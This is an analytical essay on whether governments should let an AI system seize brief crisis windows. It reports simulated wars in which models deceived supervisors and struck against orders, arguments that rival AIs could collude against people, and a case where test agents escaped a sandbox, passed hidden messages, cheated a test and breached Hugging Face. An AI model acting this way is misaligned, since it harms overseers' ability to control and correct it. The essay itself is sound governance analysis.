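Experiments give some reason for caution about AI advisers in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played the leaders of nations in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, although violent actions were less common than peaceful ones and nuclear strikes were rare. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Models may behave differently in a simulated war than they would with real weapons, so these results are weak evidence of how often C would mislead anyone, but they are a reason not to assume that it would be a neutral adviser.

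Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the people who judge whether the country is under attack from those who respond. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally, though everyone they asked agreed. The governments could copy this by having C report windows and giving D, a system from a different company, the power to act. C would then gain nothing from a false report, unless it was working with D.

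### Would rival AI systems leave openings for people?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, sets out why AI systems that match or exceed people at most tasks might ally against people. People sometimes propose to control powerful AI systems by playing them off against each other. They reason that systems that do not share people's goals probably do not share each other's either, so each should be willing to betray the rest for a reward.

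The essay begins with two technical routes to an alliance among AI systems. Very capable systems may come to reason so similarly that each can predict the others' decisions, which would let them cooperate without communicating. They may also learn to specify their own goals exactly, and could then jointly build a successor whose goals combine theirs in agreed proportions and hand everything over to it. People couldn't join this agreement because they couldn't check the successor's goals.

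The essay's main argument assumes only that powerful parties negotiate with each other faster than with anyone else. In its example, two industrial nations that hate each other both want to colonise a small tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead the second nation's forces into a trap in return for the first's protection. The offer is good, and the first nation considers it. But before its envoys next meet the tribe, they meet the second nation's envoys many times, on matters worth more to both nations. Hints about the plot come up as bargaining points, the second nation makes a better offer, and the two agree to cheat the tribe.

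If that is right, the governments would rarely see an opening like B's. A and B could exchange thousands of offers while a duty officer was still reading C's summary. If A would rather take a tenth of B's computing power by agreement than see the governments install a shutdown switch on B that they might later demand for A too, it would call off its attack and the opening would close early. An opening that lasted long enough for people to notice would be more likely to be a trap.

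A commenter replied that the systems would probably not all be equally hostile. Those that partly shared people's goals would form a coalition centred on people, and the others would form a weaker one out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. The commenter also disputed the history, arguing that colonial powers fought each other constantly, that various tribes chose sides, and that the choice seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Someone then asked how often colonised peoples came out ahead by playing both sides, and the commenter did not claim that they generally had.

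Both of them can be right about the colonies. The colonial powers were too hostile to each other to cooperate for long, so there were openings between them, but the tribes still lost most of their land because whichever power won each conflict was stronger than they were. This suggests that in the forty-minute case, real openings between A and B would occur, and that using one might help the governments for a while without making them safe.

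The commenter's coalition also brings back the problem of the adviser. If people need partly aligned AI systems to use an opening, they have to know which systems are partly aligned, and C would claim to be one whether or not it was.

Another commenter doubted that AIs would collude at all, because engineers can build AI services that keep no memory between requests and do not know who sent them. The governments could build D this way and give it one narrow task at a time. But they do not control how others build A and B, and a C without memory could hardly follow a crisis from one minute to the next.

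### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgement

The governments could avoid judging windows by adopting a fixed rule never to take an irreversible step inside a fast window. The rule would still let them do the equivalent of starting the bombers' engines, such as moving their own systems to safety or waking ministers. Even these steps carry some risk, because rivals can see them. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

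The alternative is to judge each opening when it appears. Suppose C examines 1,000 openings, of which ten are decisive. It recognises nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. That makes about 58 flags, of which fewer than one in six are correct. Suppose instead that the governments act only if D, which has the same error rates but errs independently of C, also flags the opening. The false flags fall from about 50 to between two and three, but the two systems jointly flag only about eight of the ten decisive openings.

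| Policy over 1,000 openings | False moves | Decisive windows caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act inside a window | 0 | 0 |
| Act whenever C flags a window | about 50 | 9 |
| Act only when C and D agree | 2 or 3 | 8 |
| As above, when rivals stage 100 more openings and half of them fool both systems | about 52 | 8 |

On these invented numbers, judgement with two independent checks looks much better than the rule. But if D learned from the same data as C and watched the same sensors, it would repeat C's mistakes, and the third policy would do no better than the second. The last row is even worse for judgement because a rival, unlike a faulty chip, will keep improving its traps until they pass the test.

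The fixed rule removes the reasons for creating false windows. B gains nothing by faking a collapse if the governments will not move either way, and C gains no authority by exaggerating. Governments can also debate the rule openly for months before settling it, and outsiders can check whether they followed it. If ministers judged each case separately, they would have to win the argument against whoever was most alarmed within forty minutes.

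People on duty also exercise less judgement than their role suggests. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, the officers had sensor data showing that no attack was under way, but they still worked through their checklists, which gave them no way to declare that they didn't trust the display. Strategic Air Command's standing instruction was to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After the incident, it gave duty officers a better rule, which they didn't have to devise during an alarm. Under most conditions, they were to compare the sensors with NORAD's data before alerting the bombers.

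But a rule that ignores C's reports will also ignore them when they are right. If B's collapse is real, and forty minutes of pressure would win the governments a shutdown switch they will never have another chance to get, they must still wait two days under the rule. By the time they saw that the rule had failed, changing it would be no use. Rivals can also plan around the rule. If A knows that the governments never move within two days, it can try to finish within one day anything they would want to stop.

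Adding "unless the window is decisive" to the rule doesn't solve this, because C would then have a reason to call windows decisive, and rivals a reason to make their traps look decisive. An exception is harder to abuse if it depends on facts that sensors can check. For instance, the governments might allow C to demand inspectors, and nothing more, if grid meters and satellites both showed that B's data centres were down. B could still switch them off on purpose, but it would learn little from a demand that the governments had already published. Such a narrow exception would still miss a decisive window that nobody foresaw.

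## What is given up by delegating in order to catch windows?

If the governments decide to let C use an opening like B's collapse, they would give up some control, though handing over a task does not always reduce it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. If C obtains a shutdown switch from B, the governments will not have chosen the terms, but they may be better able to get what they want from B than they were before.

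Chin and colleagues also count the ability to change goals as part of control. The governments lose much more if they later want different terms, or want to do without C, and cannot make the change. How much they give up by delegating therefore depends mostly on whether they can still change their minds a year later.

### Approval without review

Having a duty officer approve C's proposals is a weaker safeguard when windows are shorter. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 proposals are bad. A full review takes two hours and catches 40 of them, while a one-minute look catches only the 10 that are obviously absurd. If windows last an afternoon, the officer can do full reviews, and 10 bad proposals get through. If they last ten minutes, she only has time for a quick look, and 40 get through, even though the official procedure is the same. If they last ten seconds, she can't review proposals at all.

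The window is also too short for her to resolve her doubts by asking for more evidence, so asking has the same effect as refusing. She would probably be blamed more for refusing a real opening than for approving a bad proposal. If she refused, C's records would show exactly what she missed, whereas if she approved, she would have followed the advice of a system that her superiors chose.

Soldiers already approve AI proposals quickly. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals to suggest targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. She describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at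 first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the system had flagged each target.

At 5,000 targets a day, one appears about every 17 seconds. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 833 hours of work a day, or 104 people on eight-hour shifts. The US military could afford that, so more staff can solve the problem of volume. Extra reviewers help much less with a single target that will be gone in ten minutes, because 104 people can't read one file much faster than two can.

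Manson's figures describe how much the system can process, not how long anyone spent on an approval. The targeter's clicks show that he usually agreed, and he may have been right to. To find out, his commanders would have to mix known errors into the proposals and count how many he accepted, first with plenty of time and then with little.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that human approval proves much. One of them, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut decisions from hours to minutes. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has told senators that "humans make decisions". Mysyshyn and Hegseth can both be right, since a person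 can make the final decision without the time or information to make a different one. American law doesn't settle the matter. It holds commanders responsible for strikes but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the steps before a strike (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

The hurry can also spread to decisions that have no window. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Iran war, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) cites people briefed on preliminary findings who said the American military had used outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed the people who supplied the data, not the AI. By late March, the Pentagon had not said whether the AI system Maven picked the target or whether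 a person had checked it.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a long-established naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had its own website, and a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade. Because the base was a fixed target, analysts could have checked the coordinates at any time in the years before the war. But American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and if the preliminary findings are right, nobody did.

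Maven has less authority than C would need. Commanders keep the formal decision, and no public account suggests that anyone has authorised Maven to wait for a rival's moment of weakness and strike. Some people want systems that could do this. Alex Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, wrote that AI agents would adapt battle strategies in real time to exploit an enemy's weaknesses (quoted in Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*).

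### Why the authority tends to stay

If an officer can't approve actions quickly enough, C needs authority of its own. The governments might try to limit that authority to emergencies by locking C's powers until a window appears, but a person or a sensor would then have to unlock them within minutes. A person would face the same problem as the duty officer, and a sensor could unlock them only in situations that somebody had described in advance.

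The need to prepare weakens the lock further. To force terms on B within forty minutes, C needs an up-to-date map of B's networks and a way to reach them. It has to gather that knowledge all year, so even a locked C would have standing access to a powerful rival's systems.

Rivals will also change their behaviour once C exists. B had little reason to worry about governments that needed two days to act, but once C can act in forty minutes, B has a reason to learn to recover in five. A has a reason to give its own systems wider authority. Suppose that in its first year C wins three openings that the governments would otherwise have missed. Two years later the rivals have adapted and C wins none, but the governments cannot safely switch it off because it blocks three attacks a year that are too fast for people to stop. Without C they would be worse off than before they built it, because their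 rivals are now faster.

People also get worse at the work they hand over. An officer who reviews C's terms gets practice at judging proposals but not at working out her own, which is how she learned to judge them. Her reviews may still sound competent long after she has lost the ability to negotiate alone. The better C performs, the more a parallel team of human negotiators looks like a waste of money.

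Outsiders who try to narrow the authority delegated to AI may meet resistance. Anthropic's Claude helped flag potential targets in the Iran war, and Lyngaas describes a legal battle between the Pentagon and Anthropic after the company insisted on some limits on the use of its technology. The dispute is over a supplier's conditions, so it is only a loose parallel to a government withdrawing authority it granted itself, but it does show that a military that values speed will fight over limits.

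### RAND's model of who can decide

A government could gradually go through all these steps without ever choosing to give up control. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this gradual loss of control. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

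Moon and Boudreaux's basic unit is the *decisive coalition*, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members. They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

Imagine five ministers who decide by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three people. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI can change this picture:

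- **Human disenfranchisement.** People drop out of the decision. If two ministers leave their part to an automated process and stop voting, any two of the remaining three can decide, and the ten minimal coalitions fall to three.
- **AI enfranchisement.** AI systems become members. If C takes one of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but six of them include C. If AI systems take three seats, they can decide alone, and the two remaining ministers can decide nothing without them. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so only the third measurement, who belongs to them, reveals the change.
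- **AI agenda control.** C has no vote but chooses which options the ministers see. All ten coalitions still consist of people. But if three ministers would have preferred terms that C left out, they cannot adopt them, so adopting those terms really takes three ministers and C.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three and almost invisible. The governments give C this kind of control when they let it propose terms for an officer to approve.

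Moon and Boudreaux also identify an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An older construction in social choice theory shows how a group can end up there. In the majority vote, ministers 1, 2 and 3 can decide, and so can ministers 3, 4 and 5, but minister 3, the only one in both groups, cannot decide alone. If the rules change so that whenever two coalitions can each decide, the members they share can decide too, then the members who belong to every decisive coalition form a core that can decide everything, and no group can decide anything without the whole core.

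Mathematicians call such a family of coalitions a filter. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a paper on combining individual judgements, explains that the core shrinks to a single member, a dictator, if the rules also ensure that exactly one side can decide whenever the members are split into two groups. A core with two members, x and y, would break this condition, because every decision would need both of them, so neither x alone nor everybody except x could decide.

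The number of coalitions is not a reliable warning sign by itself. In the forty-minute case every government has to accept the same terms, so the only minimal coalition is the one that contains them all. Taken literally, that meets the definition of the end state without any AI, but the governments still have their agency because every member of the coalition is human. If C's consent becomes necessary too, and the governments then leave one decision after another to C, the coalition shrinks until only C is left.

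Writing for RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not get out of the end state. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The last two make a return difficult. The first is built into the structure, because if nobody can decide anything without C, that includes the decision to remove C.

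The governments could try to avoid this by reserving for people the power to cancel C's authority, by a vote in which C has no part. C would then not be decisive for every choice. But counting coalitions shows only whose agreement a decision needs, not whether anyone will carry it out. If C can force terms on B, it may also be able to ignore the vote, a situation Kokotajlo calls a trust handoff.

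Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one system handles. These measurements are most useful as trends. A government that gives C authority over fast windows accepts from the first day that people will have little time to decide, so it would have to watch the other two measures more closely.

### Could AI systems hand authority back?

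Boudreaux's first reason allows that AI systems might choose to return power. An AI system that shared people's goals might conclude that they had delegated by mistake, perhaps because they overestimated the danger from a rival. It might finish a limited job and stop. It might also return the decision if the rest of the job required it to become much more capable, or to work in conditions where nobody had tested it, because it could not vouch for itself there. Even a system with somewhat wrong goals might be honest enough to admit them. AI systems might also negotiate a slower pace with one another than people had, which would give people more time to resume control.

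The argument is weakest when the governments need it most, which is when they have misjudged C and cannot count on it to hand anything back. If C would return its authority when asked, it was already fairly safe to trust. The possibility that C would do so lowers the average loss from delegating but leaves the worst case as bad as before.

When windows are brief, even a trustworthy C could have good reason to keep its powers for as long as the rivalry lasted. The governments appointed it because A was too fast for them, and if A is still fast, returning the authority would leave them too slow again. C would be most likely to return its powers after the rivalry had ended, when the governments had gone a long time without practice in using them.

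So the governments would need to stay able to take the authority back. To practice, they could handle one crisis in five without C, from the first report to the final terms, and accept that they would miss any fast window in it. They would lose least by doing this while most windows are minor. Officials would probably be tempted to cancel the exercise in any crisis that looked important.

### The attack on Hugging Face

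In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents narrow authority. In a test called ExploitGym, it allowed each agent to attack a piece of software inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

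OpenAI let the agents install software through a package manager called Artifactory, which gave them a way out because it could reach the internet to download packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents made Artifactory send other requests for them and left one another messages in its files and folder names. An agent stuck on its task could ask for help, and others began to divide up the work.

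Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. He was one of three outside investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In their full report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack.

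The agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer by cheating, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how they found it. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

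In OpenAI's account, an agent about to run code on Hugging Face's servers stopped because it recognised that it had no permission. A second agent posted "GO" on the board and invented a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no authority to give it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

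OpenAI took much longer to work out what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using the message board and the internet |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding Artifactory, and agents regain internet access and set up a new board |
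| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI identified its own agents 69 days after the first note, nine days after they began running commands at Hugging Face, and four days after the victim went public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on. Even if the governments could cancel C's authority within an hour, somebody would first have to notice the need, which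 took OpenAI weeks.

Agents may behave like this less often in ordinary use than the incident suggests. OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' systems have. When it later reran the test with its standard ChatGPT instructions and software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both estimates about its own systems, and it improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warning signs in May and the six days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

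Nobody had authorised these agents to exploit a rival's weakness or ordered them to defeat Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents with narrow permissions can do far more than their owner intended. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the owner wants the attack. To let C force terms on B, the governments would have to deliberately grant much of the access that OpenAI tried to withhold.

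OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns. Automatic shutdowns would also be standing delegation, since a machine would act before people had decided. But a machine that may only stop things has much less power than one that may attack, and people can usually restart a test that it stopped by mistake.

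### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

The invented six-minute limit appeared in one exchange among tens of thousands. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compares how language models behave with and without deadlines, though in a game and on a small scale. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for 21 games in all.

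On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended move, then secretly chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once. The options ran from surrender through protests and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes, and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Nine games had no stated deadline, and twelve ended at a turn that the models knew in advance.

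| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves. The deadline changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Without a deadline, its highest move in a typical game scored 175, which is nuclear posturing, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, its typical highest move scored 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn. The game included random accidents that could make a move more extreme than intended, and one turned this choice into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself, but Gemini did once, by the fourth turn of a game.

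GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was cracking. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. People could make the same mistake when they decide whether to trust C. Testers who had watched GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have called it passive, perhaps too passive, and would have learned little about what it does when time is running out. Authority over fast windows is used only under that time pressure, so the tests would have to include it too.

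Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a regime about to fall, so he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story around it. GPT-5.2 played only four open-ended games against other models, so a few different results would change the percentages a great deal. The games also gave the models authority from the start, so the results don't show what happens when people grant it to exploit a rival's weakness. A few trials in *AI as Strategist*, which the study describes as anecdotal evidence, raise a related worry that AI agents may come to trade dozens of moves a day while people can only watch.

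The deadlines limited the number of turns, not how long a model could reason on each one. They changed how much a model would risk as its chance ran out. In the scenarios that ended at a fixed turn, a side that was behind at that point had lost for good. When the forty-minute window closes, by contrast, the governments are back where they were the day before, and a system that can accept that outcome has little reason to gamble. But no model in any of the 21 games chose one of the eight options for giving ground, and the most any of them did was return to its starting position. If the governments told C that a window was decisive, they would put it in much the same position as GPT-5.2 on its last turn.

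## How can the two costs be compared?

A government that lets brief openings pass loses a little each time, while one that delegates to AI to seize them usually loses nothing but may lose everything at a single opening. A small model can put both losses on the same scale. All its numbers are illustrative, and modest changes to them reverse the result, so the model is mainly useful for working out what each side has to believe.

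Suppose the governments start with an influence of 1, which stands for everything they can still decide or reverse. They face *n* windows, one after another. If they forgo, each window costs them a fraction *m* of the influence they have left, so after *n* windows they keep

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If they delegate, C catches every window and rivals gain nothing on them. But each time C acts, there is a probability *p* that the governments lose all their influence for good, because C turns on them or makes a mistake that nobody can undo. The probability that they still have everything after *n* windows is

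(1 − *p*)ⁿ

They otherwise have nothing, so this is also what they keep on average. The two policies are equal when *p* = *m*, however many windows there are.

With 100 windows and an *m* of 0.2 per cent, forgoing leaves the governments with 0.82, a certain loss of about 18 per cent. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, delegating carries a 9.5 per cent chance of losing everything and leaves 0.90 on average, which is better than forgoing. If *p* is 0.5 per cent, the chance of losing everything is 39 per cent and the average is 0.61, so forgoing is much better. The governments would struggle to tell these two versions of C apart, because the riskier one would have a 78 per cent chance of getting through its first fifty windows without a disaster.

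Forgoing and delegating can also have the same average outcome but very different risks. When *p* and *m* are both 0.2 per cent, forgoing leaves 0.82 of the influence for certain, while delegating gives an 82 per cent chance of keeping all of it and an 18 per cent chance of keeping none. A government that would be fairly content with a reduced share should prefer the certain outcome. If half the influence is worth 71 per cent as much as all of it (a square-root rule), the break-even *p* falls to about half of *m*. If coming second is worth little, so that half the influence is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, the break-even *p* rises to about twice *m*.

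Some people think no such calculation should apply to a risk of total loss. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that anyone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. If the risk is one in ten thousand each time, the chance of ruin after ten thousand exposures is 63 per cent. The argument is correct but doesn't settle this case, because a forgoer's share also shrinks towards zero. If the governments lost 0.2 per cent of their influence at each window, they would have only about 14 per cent left after 1,000 windows. But they would see the loss happening and could change their policy when they were down to 70 per cent, whereas a delegator might get no warning.

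### Decisive windows, standing authority and rivals

So far every missed window has caused the same loss. Suppose that each window also has a probability *q* of being decisive, meaning that a government that forgoes it loses everything. The governments can seldom recognise a decisive window in time, so they have to include that loss in the average. The break-even *p* then rises to almost exactly *m* + *q*. If *q* is 0.1 per cent, the break-even is 0.3 per cent, and forgoing 100 windows leaves 0.74 instead of 0.82.

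Because C would hold its authority all year, it is more realistic to replace *p* with a yearly risk, *r*, that the governments lose everything, whether or not a window opens. If there are *k* windows a year, forgoing costs roughly *k*(*m* + *q*) a year, so delegating pays when

*r* < *k*(*m* + *q*)

With a window every month and *m* + *q* still at 0.3 per cent, the break-even yearly risk is about 3.6 per cent. With one window every five years it is 0.06 per cent, or about one in 1,700, because C would be dangerous all the time but rarely useful. The shortcut fails when windows are very frequent. With one a day, it gives a break-even risk of 110 per cent, while the exact figure is about 67 per cent. Frequent windows are probably also smaller, like the races on the London Stock Exchange. The governments need to know how much they lose in a year by standing aside, and they can't work that out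 from the number of windows alone.

If rivals delegate too, they will reach some windows before C does. If C catches only a fraction *c* of the windows, the governments still lose *m* + *q* on average at each of the rest, so delegating is worthwhile only when *r* is below about *ck*(*m* + *q*). If C catches half, the break-even yearly risk falls from 3.6 to about 1.8 per cent. But rivals who delegate also increase the loss from each missed window, because they take what the governments leave. If they triple that loss and leave C only a third of the windows, the break-even risk returns to 3.6 per cent.

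This table shows the average influence left after ten years with one window a month, an *m* of 0.2 per cent and a *q* of 0.1 per cent. Forgoing the windows leaves 0.70.

| Yearly risk from standing delegation | C catches every window | C catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 3% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The governments can't choose a row and a column separately, because a C strong enough to catch most windows is also more dangerous to them. Limiting C's powers would lower both *c* and *r*. The best version of C may therefore be a mediocre one, fast enough to catch the easy windows but too weak to be a threat.

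### What waiting is worth

In the model, the governments choose a policy once and keep it. In practice they could forgo openings for a year, study C, and then decide. Economists have a theory of what it is worth to keep a choice open in this way, which began with decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody can undo the development and its future benefits are uncertain. They showed that if better information is coming, the case for waiting is stronger than the average benefits suggest. Economists now usually call the extra value option value or quasi-option value.

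Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm builds now, it expects receipts worth $1,100 and a profit of $300. If it waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen, when the factory will be worth $1,650 and the profit will be $850. Because that profit has a one-in-two chance and comes a year later, it is worth $386 today, so waiting is worth $86 more than building now.

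The firm gains only if it cannot get its $800 back and is able to wait. Fisher (1997) showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the simplest environmental and business versions are formally equivalent, and that in both, delay has value only because the decision maker learns something from it.

Delegating to C resembles building the factory, because the governments may be unable to take the authority back. Suppose that:

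- never delegating is worth 0.80 to them;
- delegating to a trustworthy system is worth 1, and to an untrustworthy one 0;
- C is untrustworthy with a probability of 0.3;
- waiting a year costs 4 per cent of whatever they end up with, but settles whether C is trustworthy.

Delegating now is worth 0.70 and never delegating is worth 0.80, so if the governments had to choose today, they would choose never to delegate. If they wait, they have a 70 per cent chance of finding that C is trustworthy, which is worth 1, and a 30 per cent chance of finding that it isn't, which leaves them with 0.80. The average is 0.94, or about 0.90 after the 4 per cent charge, so waiting is better than either delegating now or deciding never to delegate.

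The 4 per cent is close to the loss from a year of monthly windows in the model above, which is about 3.5 per cent. In this example, waiting remains better than never delegating until the year's loss reaches about 15 per cent. The governments could lose everything in a single decisive window, so they should not wait if they think the chance of one during the year is more than about 15 per cent.

Option value doesn't always favour waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step, not that irreversible steps are always wrong. If the chance that C is untrustworthy were 5 per cent instead of 30, delegating now and waiting would each be worth about 0.95, and if the chance were any lower, the governments should delegate at once. Pindyck warns that a firm may have to invest quickly when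 a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

Waiting can have irreversible effects too. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes this point about climate change. A government that delays avoids spending money it can't recover, but it may also allow warming it can't reverse. Similarly, a government that holds back from delegating to AI avoids a mistake it could not undo, but its rivals may make gains that it can't reverse.

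### Does a year settle it?

The weakest assumption in the example is that a year of study reveals whether C is trustworthy. Suppose instead that the tests never reject a trustworthy system but miss some untrustworthy ones. Waiting beats never delegating only if the tests catch more than about 56 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. If they catch half, waiting a year is worth 0.79, slightly less than the 0.80 from never delegating.

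More testing time helps a little. If each year of testing reduces the value by 4 per cent and catches half of the remaining untrustworthy systems, the value after two years is about 0.81. A third year would lower it slightly, because the loss from further delay would outweigh the benefit of catching more untrustworthy systems.

The average catch rate may also make the tests look better than they are. A merely incompetent system will probably fail some of them, but one that wants power has a reason to behave well until it gets it. Suppose that of the 30 per cent, 10 points are incompetent systems that the tests always catch and 20 points are deceivers that always pass. The tests then catch only a third, and a C that passes still has about a 22 per cent chance of being untrustworthy. Delegating to it is worth 0.78, so the governments should refuse even after a perfect test record, and the year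 of testing cannot change their decision.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, information comes only from acting, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil. Critics of Arrow and Fisher pointed out that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann agree, but think independent learning is often more relevant to environmental decisions, because biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down.

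Economists disagree on the same point. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that if people can discover harms only through real use, faster adoption is often better, especially if it is reversible.

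In Gans's model, AI brings a benefit in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage larger than the benefit. Take a benefit of 1, damage of 4, and a second period that counts for 0.9 of the first. A planner who learns nothing should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If full use in the first period reveals any harm, and the planner can then stop, adoption pays up to a probability of about 39 per cent. The planner accepts a likely loss in the first period for the chance of safe use in the second. If the planner can't stop, full adoption pays only up to about 15 per cent, and at 25 per cent the best choice is to adopt by half. (These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's manuscript of January 2024, where some of the printed formulas contain slips.)

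C combines the worst parts of both cases. Testers can do independent learning by studying C in simulated crises without giving it any power. But they can't know for certain what C does with real authority until it has some, and if it then behaves badly, the governments may not be able to stop it. Gans's argument for acceleration is strongest for uses of AI that people can switch off, so it supports trying C on many small tasks much more strongly than it supports giving C power over B.

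A limited trial is a third choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies deciding when to adopt AI, compares full deployment and waiting with a pilot that costs less and lets the company learn how well the technology works there. The governments could pilot C by letting it act in small windows, where it could win or lose at most a few hours of computing time.

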